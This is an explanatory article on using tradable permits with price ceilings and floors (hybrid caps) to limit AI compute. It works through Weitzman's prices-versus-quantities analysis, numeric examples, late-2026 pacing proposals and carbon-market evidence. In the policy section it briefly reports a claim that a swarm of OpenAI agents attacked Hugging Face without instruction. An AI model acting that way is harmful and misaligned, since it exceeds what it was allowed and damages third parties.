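# Price ceilings, price floors and hybrid caps for AI compute

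## What are caps, taxes and hybrids, and what would they limit in AI?

A hybrid cap limits an activity that harms other people. A regulator issues a fixed number of tradable permits for the activity, sells more if their price reaches a preset ceiling, and takes some off the market if the price falls to a preset floor. Economists developed the scheme for pollution, and several carbon markets use versions of it. In 2026 some people who want to slow the development of advanced AI proposed limits on compute, the computation that developers use to build and run AI systems. Such a limit could be a hybrid cap.

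### Taxes and permits

An externality is an effect of a decision on someone other than the decision-maker, which the decision-maker doesn't take into account. Pollution is the standard example. An AI developer pays for its chips and electricity, but if its model later helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears the cost. The developer therefore has reason to use more compute than it would if it had to pay for all the expected damage.

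A government can correct this by taxing each unit of the activity, as Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920. It can also cap the total and let firms trade permits for shares of it, an idea that the book chapter *Prices versus quantities* credits to J. H. Dales (1968).

Suppose two developers, A and B, use compute in equal units. After the cost of chips and power, the first unit is worth $10 million to A, the second $9 million, and so on down to $1 million for the tenth. B has fewer good uses for compute, so its values run from $6 million for the first unit down to $1 million for the sixth. The value of one more unit to its user is called its marginal value, and it falls because each developer runs its best projects first. With no limit, A uses ten units and B uses six.

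Now a regulator caps the total at eight units and gives each developer four permits. A fifth unit would be worth 6 to A, while B's fourth is worth only 3 to B, so both gain if B sells A a permit at a price in between. Both gain from a second sale too, since A's sixth unit is worth 5 and B's third is worth 4. Trade then stops because A's seventh unit is worth only 4, while B's second is worth 5. A ends with six permits and B with two, and the permit price settles at about 4.5. The eight units now produce 56 of value instead of 52. A tax of 4.5 per unit would have produced the same allocation, because A has six uses worth more than that and B has two.

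The regulator must also consider marginal harm, the expected damage to others from one more unit. The best total is the one at which marginal value falls to the level of marginal harm. A regulator who knew both curves could reach that total with either a cap or a tax.

Permit trading assumes that a unit of compute is equally harmful whoever uses it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can do better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Compute used by different developers may well not be perfectly substitutable. A market moves permits to the highest bidder, which could be the developer with the worst security.

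### Choosing before the cost is known

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when a regulator has to set a tax or a cap without knowing the cost and benefit curves. The regulator finds out what the limit costs only afterwards. Weitzman pointed out that even the engineers closest to production could not identify in advance the cheapest way to meet various targets.

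A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. Suppose that after the regulator sets the tax or cap, a better training method makes every unit worth 3 more to both developers. Under the tax of 4.5, A now buys nine units and B buys five, so total compute rises from eight units to fourteen. Under the cap, total compute stays at eight units and the permit price rises from 4.5 to about 7.5.

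Which of these mistakes is worse depends on how quickly marginal harm rises. If every unit does 4.5 of harm, the six extra units are worth 36 and do 27 of harm, so the cap forgoes a net gain of 9. If marginal harm climbs steeply, from 5.5 for the ninth unit to 7.5 for the tenth and 15.5 for the fourteenth, the six extra units are still worth 36 but do 63 of harm, so the tax leaves society 27 worse off than the cap would.

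Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices over quantities generalises this:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 B''}{2C''^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''}$$

He wrote it for something desirable, such as clean air, so for AI the quantity in question is the compute that developers give up. $\Delta$ is the expected gain, in money, from using a tax instead of a cap. $C''$ is the rate at which the marginal cost of giving up compute rises, which is the steepness of the marginal value curve. $B''$ is the slope of the marginal benefit of giving it up. It is negative, and its size is the steepness of the marginal harm curve. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, i.e. the average squared gap between its estimate and the truth. With $v$ for the steepness of marginal value and $h$ for the steepness of marginal harm, the formula becomes

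$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 (v-h)}{2v^2}$$

This result follows from comparing the errors under a tax and a cap. Suppose marginal value is higher than expected by an amount $s$. Ideally compute would grow by $s/(v+h)$, to the point where marginal value and marginal harm are equal again. A tax lets it grow by $s/v$, which is too much, and a cap doesn't let it grow at all. The loss from missing the ideal total by a distance $d$ is $(v+h)d^2/2$, the area of the triangle between the two curves. The cap's loss minus the tax's loss is therefore $s^2(v-h)/(2v^2)$, and averaging over the regulator's possible errors replaces $s^2$ with $\sigma^2$. In the example, $s$ is 3 and $v$ is one half, because a price drop of 1 brings in two more units, one from each developer. The expression gives 9 with flat harm and −27 with harm that climbs by 2 per unit, as before.

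A cap is the better tool exactly when the marginal harm curve is steeper than the marginal value curve. When a little more of the activity does much more damage, getting the quantity right matters more than sparing firms a high price. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, which offering a set price per flight might not secure.

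Uncertainty about harm affects Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps only if it is not independent of uncertainty about cost. He showed that a cap becomes more attractive when harm and cost tend to rise together. This seems quite likely for compute, since a training breakthrough that makes each unit more valuable could also make it more dangerous. The steepness of marginal value also matters. If developers would use vast extra amounts of compute at almost the same value per unit, a tax set slightly too low would allow an enormous quantity. If chip factories are already at full capacity, a tax and a cap lead to nearly the same total, so the choice hardly matters. Weitzman's impression was that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can.

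The formula is also a local approximation that assumes the marginal curves are straight and the regulator's error is small. It can show which way each consideration pushes, but its numerical output for AI would not be reliable. Later work has modified the result somewhat. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, found that when several jurisdictions regulate side by side and their uncertainties are independent, each can still choose its own tool by the same comparison of slopes. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, showed that in their basic model, a cap that the government revises as it learns, with permits that firms can trade across time, can reach the ideal outcome in every period, while a tax that stays fixed between revisions cannot.

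Weitzman compared a single price with a single quantity because both are simple. He conceded that there was no good reason in principle to rule out something like a two-tiered price system, and the hybrid cap, which Marc Roberts and Michael Spence set out in 1976, is such a scheme. Suppose the regulator in the example keeps its cap of eight but promises to sell extra permits at 6.5 each, the price ceiling. When the new training method arrives, developers buy two extra permits and total compute reaches ten, between the cap's eight and the tax's fourteen. The two units beyond the cap are called the overshoot. Suppose the regulator also promises to withdraw permits whenever their price would drop below 2.5, the price floor. If every unit turned out to be worth 3 less than expected, the permit price would otherwise fall to about 1.5, so the regulator would withdraw two permits and the total would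 fall to six. A ceiling and a floor together are called a price collar, and a cap that developers cannot raise by paying is called a hard cap.

### What "AI compute" can mean

The two developers traded "units" of compute, and a real scheme would have to define that unit. "Compute" can mean either the hardware or the number of operations it carries out. Engineers count these operations in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled, rather than its speed.

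The narrowest limit would apply to a single training run, the computation that produces one model. Governments have already set thresholds at this level. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, set reporting requirements above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Under either rule, developers could exceed the threshold but would then face paperwork and testing. A limit on the size of a run would also not limit the number of runs. There is also no agreed way to count a run's compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training (the long first stage on broad data), while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

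A company's research compute over a year is a wider category that includes experiments and failed runs as well as the next model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of one company's compute: 64% goes to capabilities R&D (research that makes models more able), 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that catch misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. Research compute is probably the closest of the possible targets to what people who want to slow AI have in mind, but targeting it requires somebody to sort workloads by purpose.

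A cap could also cover inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer requests. One answer takes very little, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that over a widely used model's life, its answers can take several orders of magnitude more computation in total than its training. Across Larsen and Dean's whole company, however, research still uses more than three times as much as customers do. Capping inference would affect ordinary users, but exempting it would leave open a route to better performance, since letting a model compute for longer on each question often improves its answers.

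Finally, a regulator could cap the stock of chips. A chip that carries out $10^{15}$ operations a second would do about $3 \times 10^{22}$ in a year if it ran continuously, so a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs at least 3,200 such chips for a year, or 38,000 for a month. Chips are physical objects and hard to make in secret, but limiting their number restricts harmless uses as well as risky ones.

Compute appeals to regulators because they can count it. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run beforehand and an outsider can verify the figure afterwards, which is not true of "capability" or "danger". Frontier training also needs specialised hardware costing millions of dollars, so regulators have few firms to watch. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the fuller web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log every workload in GPU-hours, with the type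 of chip and the model involved, for an auditor to check. They do not think the basic version would be reliable if a company had a strong incentive to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. I expect most disputes to be about which operations were "capabilities research", since that is harder to determine than the total.

Compute is a poor measure of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for three years would end up allowing models that would have needed sixteen times as much compute when the cap was set. Improvements after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by five, and sometimes by more than twenty. Some risks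 hardly involve large models at all. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

For these reasons the article recommends using compute to trigger closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. A cap depends on the proxy much more than a trigger does, because a badly placed cap either blocks useful work or allows dangerous work, while a badly placed trigger makes a developer run some needless tests. In Weitzman's terms, the marginal harm of a FLOP rises as algorithms improve, so the regulator would have to keep re-estimating a harm curve that it could not estimate well to begin with.

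### The position in late 2026

In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a given level of capability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

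In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweighed the downsides. They worried that a political backlash would produce crude measures such as broad bans on data centres. If pacing became necessary, they wanted companies to move resources away from the riskiest research.

Larsen and Dean's November proposal would cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research at 15%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) listed pacing among five principles for legislation and again rejected a full pause. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he named a limit on compute for capabilities work as one option, but preferred rules that bar a company from training or deploying models past a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards.

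As of early December 2026, no government is known to cap total AI compute. The EU's compute threshold triggers obligations but does not cap the total. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* describes an interim rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November. It requires exporters to seek approval before shipping advanced chips to data centres anywhere that may serve Chinese companies. The rule governs who gets compute but does not limit the world total.

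Two bills in Congress would go further. Shayne Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, which opposes both, describes their terms. One would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a list of protections, which would nearly freeze the country's stock of compute. The other would halt further training or modification of any system that took $10^{25}$ or more operations to train until a new federal department has issued safety rules, and would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The second bill has had no hearing or vote. The bills' sponsors are Democrats, whose party won both chambers in the November elections, but President Trump opposes pacing and any binding regulation of AI. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*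 considers those numbers hard to reach at today's level of public concern without weakening the rules.

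## How do permits with a price ceiling and a price floor work?

A regulator that wants a hybrid cap has to choose three numbers before anyone knows how much compute will be worth. The scheme comes from a paper on pollution, Roberts and Spence's *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (1976). *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) restates its simplest version. In a version for compute, the regulator issues $L$ permits, each good for one unit. A developer pays a charge $p$ for each unit it uses beyond its permits, or receives a payment $s$ for each permit it has left over, where $s$ must not exceed $p$. Developers can also trade permits.

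A developer that holds $l$ permits and uses $x$ units therefore owes the regulator

$$
\begin{cases} p\,(x-l) & \text{if } x>l \\ -s\,(l-x) & \text{if } x\le l \end{cases}
$$

where a negative amount means that the regulator pays the developer. Using more than one's permits is legal as long as one pays for it. So $p$ is the price ceiling and $s$ is the price floor. This kind of ceiling is a safety valve, meaning that the regulator puts no limit on how many extra units it will sell at $p$.

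### Why the permit price stays between the floor and the ceiling

Developers A and B again have four permits each, with a price floor of 2.5 and a ceiling of 6.5 (in millions of dollars). If permits were trading at 8, A could sell one, pay the regulator 6.5 for the unit it used to cover, and keep the difference of 1.5. B could do the same. Everyone would want to sell and no one would want to buy, so the price would fall to 6.5. If permits were trading at 1, A could buy one, leave it unused and collect 2.5 from the regulator. Everyone would want to buy, so the price would rise to 2.5. Making a riskless profit from a price gap like this is called arbitrage, and it keeps the price from staying below the floor $s$ or above the ceiling $p$.

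The outcome between those limits depends on how much one more unit would be worth if developers used exactly $L$ units. If that marginal value lies between $s$ and $p$, it becomes the permit price and total use equals $L$. A developer with a spare permit can sell it to a rival for more than the regulator would pay, and a developer that needs a permit can buy one from a rival for less than the regulator's charge. Developers therefore use every permit, and none of them pays the charge.

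If the marginal value at $L$ is above $p$, the permit price stops at $p$. Developers buy extra permits from the regulator until the last unit is worth only $p$ to them, so total use exceeds $L$. When the new training method made every unit worth 3 more, A wanted seven units and B wanted three. B would sell its one spare permit to A for 6.5, and A would buy two more from the regulator for 13 in total.

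If the marginal value at $L$ is below $s$, total use falls below $L$. When every unit was worth 3 less than expected, A wanted five units and B only one. B would sell one permit to A for 2.5 and sell the remaining two back to the regulator for 2.5 each.

The initial distribution of permits affects who ends up with the money but not how much compute each developer uses, at least if developers take the permit price as given. A developer that received its permits for free still gives up the market price whenever it uses one instead of selling it. A government that would rather not pay AI companies for unused permits can auction all $L$ permits with a minimum price of $s$ and keep the ones that don't sell. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets*, propose an auction of this general kind, in which the bids determine both the price and the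 number of permits.

The collar also changes the effect of voluntary restraint. Under a hard cap, if B decides to run one project fewer, its permit goes to A and total compute stays the same. If the permit price is at the floor, B's permit goes back to the regulator and total compute falls by one unit. At the ceiling, it also falls by one unit, because A takes B's permit and buys one fewer extra unit. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Quantities with Prices* about climate policies that run alongside a carbon market. When the supply of permits responds to the price, those policies reduce emissions beyond what the cap achieves.

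### Why the best hybrid is never worse than the best tax or the best cap

A tax and a hard cap are both special cases of the hybrid. If the regulator sets both $s$ and $p$ to 4.5, a developer pays 4.5 for each unit above its permits and receives 4.5 for each unit below them. This is the same as paying a tax of 4.5 on every unit and getting back a fixed rebate, so $L$ no longer affects how much compute developers use. If the regulator instead sets $s$ to zero and $p$ higher than any developer would pay, nobody buys extra units or earns anything by returning permits, so the hybrid becomes an ordinary hard cap of $L$.

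A regulator choosing among all combinations of $L$, $s$ and $p$ could therefore always choose the best tax or the best cap. So the best hybrid can't do worse than either, whatever the shapes of the curves. But a regulator can easily set a hybrid that does worse than a sensible tax.

A price ceiling should also improve on a hard cap. Suppose the regulator sets $p$ just below the highest marginal value that could plausibly arise at $L$, and that $p$ is well above the marginal harm at $L$. Developers will rarely pay the charge, and when they do, they will buy only a few extra units, each worth at least $p$ and only slightly more harmful than the last unit under the cap. The gain is therefore small but positive. The argument could fail if harm jumps just beyond $L$, because even a few extra units could then do more harm than they are worth.

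### A worked example with three cases

Let $x$ be the total compute that all developers use, and let the marginal value of compute be $a-x$. When the regulator sets the rules, it knows only that $a$ is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120. Marginal harm is $x$, so the tenth unit does about 10 of damage and the fiftieth about 50. The best total is where marginal value equals marginal harm. This happens when $a-x=x$, so the best total is half of $a$, which is 40, 50 or 60 units.

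The best hard cap is 50 units and the best tax is 50 per unit. The hybrid has $L=50$, $s=40$ and $p=60$.

| Value of $a$ | Best total | Use under the cap | Use under the tax | Use under the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 120 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

In the high case the cap is 10 units too tight. The first of those units would have been worth 70 and done 50 of harm, and the last would have been worth 60 and done 60, so the average net loss is 10 per unit and the total loss is 100. The tax is 10 units too loose and also loses 100. In the low case the cap is 10 units too loose and the tax 10 units too tight, and each again loses 100. Marginal value and marginal harm are equally steep here, so Weitzman's 1974 comparison of taxes and caps comes out as a tie. Averaged over the three cases, the loss is about 67 under either policy.

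The hybrid causes no loss in any of the three cases. When $a$ is 80, the fiftieth unit is worth 30, which is below the floor of 40, so developers return permits until they are using 40 units and the last one is worth 40. When $a$ is 100, the fiftieth unit is worth 50, so the floor and ceiling have no effect. When $a$ is 120, the fiftieth unit is worth 70, which is above the ceiling of 60, so developers buy ten extra permits at 60 each. If the regulator gave the original permits away, it pays out 400 in the low case and takes in 600 in the high one.

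The loss is zero only because the regulator can set three numbers (the cap, the floor and the ceiling) to fit three cases. If $a$ were 110, the fiftieth unit would be worth exactly 60, so developers would stay at 50 units when the best total is 55, and the loss would be 25. If every value of $a$ from 80 to 120 is equally likely, the cap and the tax each lose 33.3 on average, while the hybrid loses 8.3. Raising the floor to 43.3 and lowering the ceiling to 56.7 would reduce the hybrid's average loss to 3.7.

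So the right ceiling and floor depend on the probabilities as well as the curves, even though the range of possible values is the same in both versions of the example. Kennedy and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of the scheme. To set all three numbers optimally, the regulator has to know how firms' costs are distributed in each of the three possible outcomes, and the problem can be solved exactly on paper only under very special conditions. An AI regulator would presumably have to guess. If it guessed wrong and chose $L=70$, $s=20$ and $p=30$, developers in the high case would use 90 units instead of the optimal 60, and the loss would be 900.

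### Adding steps, and why marginal harm has to rise

For developers as a group, the hybrid is a price schedule with one step. They give up $s$ for each unit up to $L$ and $p$ for each unit after that. In the example, the marginal harm curve is a sloping line that passes through this step, so the schedule roughly matches marginal harm everywhere and equals it at a few points.

More steps bring it closer to the line. In an appendix, Roberts and Spence extended their scheme to several classes of tradable permit, each with its own price. With two classes in the example, a regulator could supply the first 46 units at 42 each, the next eight at 50, and any further units at 58. If all values of $a$ between 80 and 120 are equally likely, the average loss falls from 3.7 to 1.3. With $k$ classes and the best prices, the average loss is $33.3/(2k+1)^2$. Five classes reduce it to less than 0.3, but most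 of the benefit comes from the first step.

With infinitely many classes, the price schedule coincides with the marginal harm curve. Kennedy and colleagues explain that trading makes developers behave like a single firm facing this schedule, which produces the best possible outcome whatever compute turns out to be worth. The regulator therefore needs to know only the harm curve and not the value of compute, though for AI the harm curve is probably the harder of the two to estimate. Karp and Traeger (2025), in *Smart Cap*, have since designed a carbon market whose cap adjusts directly to the market price, without separate steps.

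In a sense, then, a good hybrid is a tax whose rate rises with total use. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell objected in 2002 that economists had made taxes look worse than they were by considering only a single fixed rate. As Kang (2026) summarises their argument in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, a sufficiently flexible price schedule can do better than the simple taxes in Weitzman's comparison. The important feature of a scheme is how its price changes with the quantity, which doesn't depend on whether the scheme is called a cap or a tax.

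These results depend on marginal harm rising with quantity. If every unit of compute did 50 of harm whatever the total, a tax of 50 would give the best total in all three cases. The hybrid with a floor of 40 and a ceiling of 60 would lose 50 in the low case, because it would keep developers at 40 units when the best total was 30, and another 50 in the high case. The best hybrid would set $s$ and $p$ both at 50, which would make it the same as the tax.

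If marginal harm falls as total use rises, the hybrid's price moves in the wrong direction, because it steps up as the total rises. This could happen with AI if, for instance, the first leaked copy of a dangerous model does most of the damage. The regulator would then want a lower price when total use is higher, which means setting the charge $p$ below the payment $s$ for an unused permit. Permits can't work that way, because developers could profit just by transferring them. If the charge were 30 and the payment were 70, A could transfer all its permits to B and pay 30 on each unit they had covered, while B collected 70 for each permit. The two would split a profit of 40 per permit without changing how much compute they used. The payment therefore must not exceed the charge, and when marginal harm is falling, the hybrid can at best match the better of the tax and the cap.

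### Schemes without trading

Two years after Roberts and Spence, Weitzman (1978), in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, asked what a regulator should do if it could write any payment schedule it liked for each firm, but a firm's payment could depend only on that firm's own output. He considered it unreasonable to reward or penalise a firm for things outside its control. If the marginal curves are close to straight, and a further technical condition on the uncertainties holds, the best schedule consists of a price and a penalty for missing a target. For compute, the charge on developer $i$ would be

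$$
T_i(x_i) = t\,x_i + \frac{w}{2}\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2
$$

plus or minus a constant. Here $x_i$ is the compute that the developer uses, $\hat{x}_i$ is its target, $t$ is the expected marginal harm when everyone hits their target, and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. With $w$ at zero this is a tax, and with an enormous $w$ it is a quota. Each further unit costs the developer $t+w(x_i-\hat{x}_i)$, so the price rises smoothly where the Roberts–Spence price jumps.

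If the uncertainties are independent, the best $w$ equals the steepness of marginal harm. Suppose one developer uses all the compute in the three-case example. Then $t$ is 50, the target is 50 and $w$ is 1, so each further unit costs exactly $x$, the harm it does. The developer then chooses the best total for every value of $a$, not only for 80, 100 and 120.

The lack of trading matters once there are two developers. Suppose the same demand is split between them, so that each has a marginal value of $a_i-2x_i$ and a target of 25 units, and each $a_i$ is 80 or 120 independently of the other. If the first developer draws 120 and the second draws 80, the first stops at 31.7 units, when another unit is worth 56.7 to it, and the second stops at 18.3 units, when another is worth 43.3. Their total of 50 units is right, but moving 3.3 units from the second to the first would create about 22 of extra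 value. Under the Roberts–Spence scheme, they would trade until the permit price was 50 and they used 35 and 15 units, which is the best possible split.

Weitzman also found that $w$, the weight on the target, should be larger if developers' values tend to rise together, because each developer's extra use then adds to everyone else's. In the two-developer example, $w$ would double to 2 if both developers always drew the same number. The weight should also be larger if harm and value tend to rise together, a tendency that favoured a cap in his 1974 comparison.

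That second correlation also matters a great deal for the hybrid. If, in the three cases, whatever makes compute worth 20 more per unit also makes it 20 more harmful, and whatever makes it worth 20 less makes it 20 less harmful, the best total is 50 units in every case. A hard cap of 50 loses nothing, while the hybrid with the ceiling at 60 admits ten units that do more harm than good and loses 100. Weitzman's formula gives an infinite $w$ here, which is a quota. The best hybrid is still never worse than the best cap, since in this case the best hybrid is the hard cap. But a ceiling can let in extra units exactly when the regulator should keep the total down.

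Kennedy and colleagues thought both schemes were too complicated for most regulators, because Weitzman's needs a separate schedule for each firm and Roberts and Spence's needs a permit market. They looked for something closer to the stepped rates some regulators already charge polluters, in which a firm pays one price per unit up to a certain level and a higher price beyond it. In their version, every firm faces the same schedule and nobody trades. They proved for one kind of uncertainty, and conjectured more generally, that adding steps always helps, so the best schedule is a price that rises in a straight line with the firm's own use.

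The drawback of this simplicity is that large firms pay more for their last unit than small firms do, even if the harm is the same. The best line is therefore flatter when firms visibly differ in size, and steeper when the regulator is more uncertain about the industry as a whole.

They then compared the schemes in a simulation with two firms and 30,000 random draws of the firms' costs. On average, the total social cost (the firms' costs plus the damage) was above the lowest possible by 0.71% with the tax, 0.30% with the rising line and 0.21% with the Roberts–Spence scheme with one class of permits. In the worst draw, however, the rising line did best, with an excess of 2.7%, against 5.0% for the permits and 12.2% for the tax. These percentages are small, but the firms' own costs varied far more than the total did. In the worst draw, the tax made them almost four times as high as they should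 have been, and the permit scheme made them over two and a half times as high.

The permit scheme therefore does best on average, while the rising schedule's results vary less. It's doubtful how much of this carries over to AI. The two simulated firms looked identical to the regulator beforehand and faced no industry-wide shocks, whereas AI developers differ greatly in size and a new algorithm can change the value of compute for all of them. A large developer could also get around a rising schedule by splitting into several companies, each of which would start again at the lowest price. Splitting would gain it nothing under the Roberts–Spence scheme, where the price depends on the industry's total compute.

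### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single period. The regulator sets $L$, $s$ and $p$ once, and developers can't save permits for later or borrow from a future allocation. Weitzman gave two reasons to doubt that a regulator could avoid the need for a hybrid by correcting a tax or a cap every few months. Firms don't take rules seriously if they expect them to change soon. Firms also make investments that they can't undo, and nobody learns the true costs until firms have made those investments. Both reasons seem to apply to companies that build data centres. So the rules would have to stay in place for some time, and if demand for compute grew quickly during that time, the permit price could reach the ceiling and stay there.

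The arbitrage argument also holds only if no single developer can move the permit price. That is a reasonable assumption for a carbon market with thousands of firms, but not for frontier AI. A rich developer might buy permits to keep them from its rivals. The ceiling limits the damage, because the rivals can always buy from the regulator at $p$. But the floor makes hoarding cheaper. With the floor at 40, a developer that buys a permit for 50 and leaves it unused gets 40 back, so denying it to a competitor costs only 10. Burtraw and colleagues argue that price-responsive supply beats both fixed prices and fixed quantities, but they limit this claim to competitive environments.

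The model also leaves out cheating, since Kennedy and colleagues assume that the regulator can observe and verify every firm's emissions. A developer that hides a unit of compute saves the price of a permit, which is 60 at the ceiling in the example. If the regulator detects one hidden unit in four, it needs a fine of at least 240 to make hiding unprofitable. This fine has to be separate from $p$, the price of using an extra unit openly. Hidden compute creates a further problem at the floor, where a developer can run its chips in secret and still collect the payment for leaving its permits unused. The ceiling somewhat reduces the incentive to hide compute. Under a hard cap of 50 in the high case, an extra unit is worth 70 and a developer can get one legally only from a rival. With the ceiling, a developer never gains more than 60 by hiding a unit.

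A regulator that compares average losses also needs to know the odds and treat every unit as equally harmful. Kang drops both assumptions. In his main model, users differ in how much harm each unit does, and the regulator knows only the average. If the regulator judges each policy by its worst case, the best policy for a harmful good is a ceiling on how much each user may consume, even though the regulator could choose any price schedule. Under a price, the users who want the good most keep buying, and they may be the ones who do the most harm. If the regulator knew that they did less harm than others, a uniform tax would be best. In a supplement, Kang extends the worst-case argument to the kind of uncertainty Weitzman studied in 1974, and a quantity control is again better. These results don't quite support a hard cap with tradable permits, because Kang's limit applies to each user separately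 and trading would let the keenest users exceed it.

Finally, the model measures harm in money and assumes that society can absorb it. In the high case, the ten units beyond the cap produce 650 of value and do 550 of harm, so selling them is right. If the regulator has underestimated the harm, it can lower $L$ or raise $p$ for the next period. But if the harm is irreversible, no later adjustment can repair it, and the regulator has to weigh the value of the extra units against the chance of a permanent loss. Marginal harm may also rise far more steeply in that case than it does in this example.

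## What have price ceilings and floors done in carbon markets?

Regulators have tried price collars mainly in carbon markets, where firms must hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Economists simulated such collars before most of these markets opened.

### What the simulations predicted

*Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) compared a tax, a cap and a hybrid for limiting global greenhouse gas emissions. Pizer published a later version in 2002. In his model, emissions accumulate and warm the planet, damage rises with the square of the warming, and each further cut in emissions costs more than the one before. Because economic growth, the cost of cuts and the climate's response were all uncertain, Pizer drew thousands of random combinations of them and looked for the policies with the best average results from 2010 onwards.

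The best tax produced an expected gain of $337 billion, the best hybrid about $2 billion more, and the best cap only $69 billion, in present value and 1989 dollars. The cap achieved so little because it had to be very loose, since a tighter one would have been extremely expensive whenever the economy grew fast. It started at 13 billion tonnes of carbon a year, although the world had emitted only 8.5 billion in 1990. In about half of the random cases, emissions in 2010 would have stayed below the cap without any policy.

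The tax did well because marginal harm was almost flat. Greenhouse gases do damage through their total stock in the atmosphere. In 1995 the world emitted about 10 billion tonnes, on top of the 170 billion that had built up since pre-industrial times, so the last tonne of the year did nearly the same damage as the first. When Pizer put his slopes into Weitzman's formula, the tax came out about $10 billion ahead for 2010 alone. His simulation of the same year gave a difference of about $2 billion, so the formula gave the right ranking but overstated the tax's advantage more than fourfold.

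Governments at the time were discussing a cap at the 1990 level, which was far tighter than Pizer's best one. He simulated that cap with several price ceilings:

| Price ceiling (dollars per tonne of carbon) | Expected net gain (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 181 |
| 20 | 272 |
| 50 | 146 |
| 100 | −287 |
| None | −3,359 |

The $100 ceiling on a tonne of carbon equals about $27 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the unit that today's markets use, because a tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The chance that firms would buy extra permits at that price in 2010 was barely one in four. The ceiling still removed more than nine-tenths of the expected loss, because most of that loss came from the few cases where meeting the cap was extremely expensive.

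Pizer assumed that damage rises smoothly. He noted that marginal harm would rise steeply if damage became much worse past a threshold, and he took up catastrophes in a later study. His point about the accumulated stock is also weaker for compute. If the world's use of compute doubled every year, each year's use would be about as large as all earlier years combined, so the last unit used in a year could be a good deal more harmful than the first.

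Pizer's ceiling was an unlimited safety valve. A regulator can instead offer a limited reserve, which is a fixed stock of extra permits at a set price. Once firms have bought them all, the permit price can rise above that level. *Soft and hard price collars in a cap-and-trade system* (Fell, Burtraw and colleagues, 2012) compared the two kinds of ceiling in a model with uncertain emissions and costs. A bigger reserve always lowered expected costs, but each increase saved less than the last, and a modest reserve achieved most of the saving.

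The earlier three-case example gives a similar result. In the high case, a reserve of five units at 60 each would raise developers' total from 50 units to 55 and cut the loss from 100 to 25. The permit price would settle at 65, above the reserve price.

An unlimited ceiling saved much more in one case. In the model, firms could also use offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions outside the market. *Soft and Hard Price Collars in a Cap-and-Trade System*, a summary by Resources for the Future, the research institute where Fell worked, explains that an economic boom could make domestic cuts more expensive and foreign offsets scarcer at the same time. If such shocks last, firms can use up a limited reserve. A breakthrough in AI training would also be a lasting shock, because developers would retain the knowledge.

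Estimates of a collar's advantage over a plain cap vary by model. Resources' *Collaring Price Volatility in a Carbon Offset Market* estimates that a plain cap as strict as the US climate bills of the time might cost around 15% more per year than a collar with the same expected emissions cuts. That saving is useful but far smaller than the difference a ceiling made to Pizer's badly chosen cap.

### Why prices tend to end up at the floor or the ceiling

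Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues concluded in *Expecting the Unexpected* that the permit price in California's carbon market would probably be near its floor or ceiling between 2013 and 2020. They used only information from before the market opened. The models above might instead suggest that the price will normally lie somewhere in the middle and that a collar is insurance for unusual years.

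They first estimated emissions without a permit price, which depend on economic growth, the weather and the price of petrol, among other things. For 2015 alone, they put a 90% probability on emissions of between 316 and 390 million tonnes. They then estimated that raising the permit price from the floor to the ceiling would cut emissions by only about 35 million tonnes over all eight years, or 1.4% of the permits issued.

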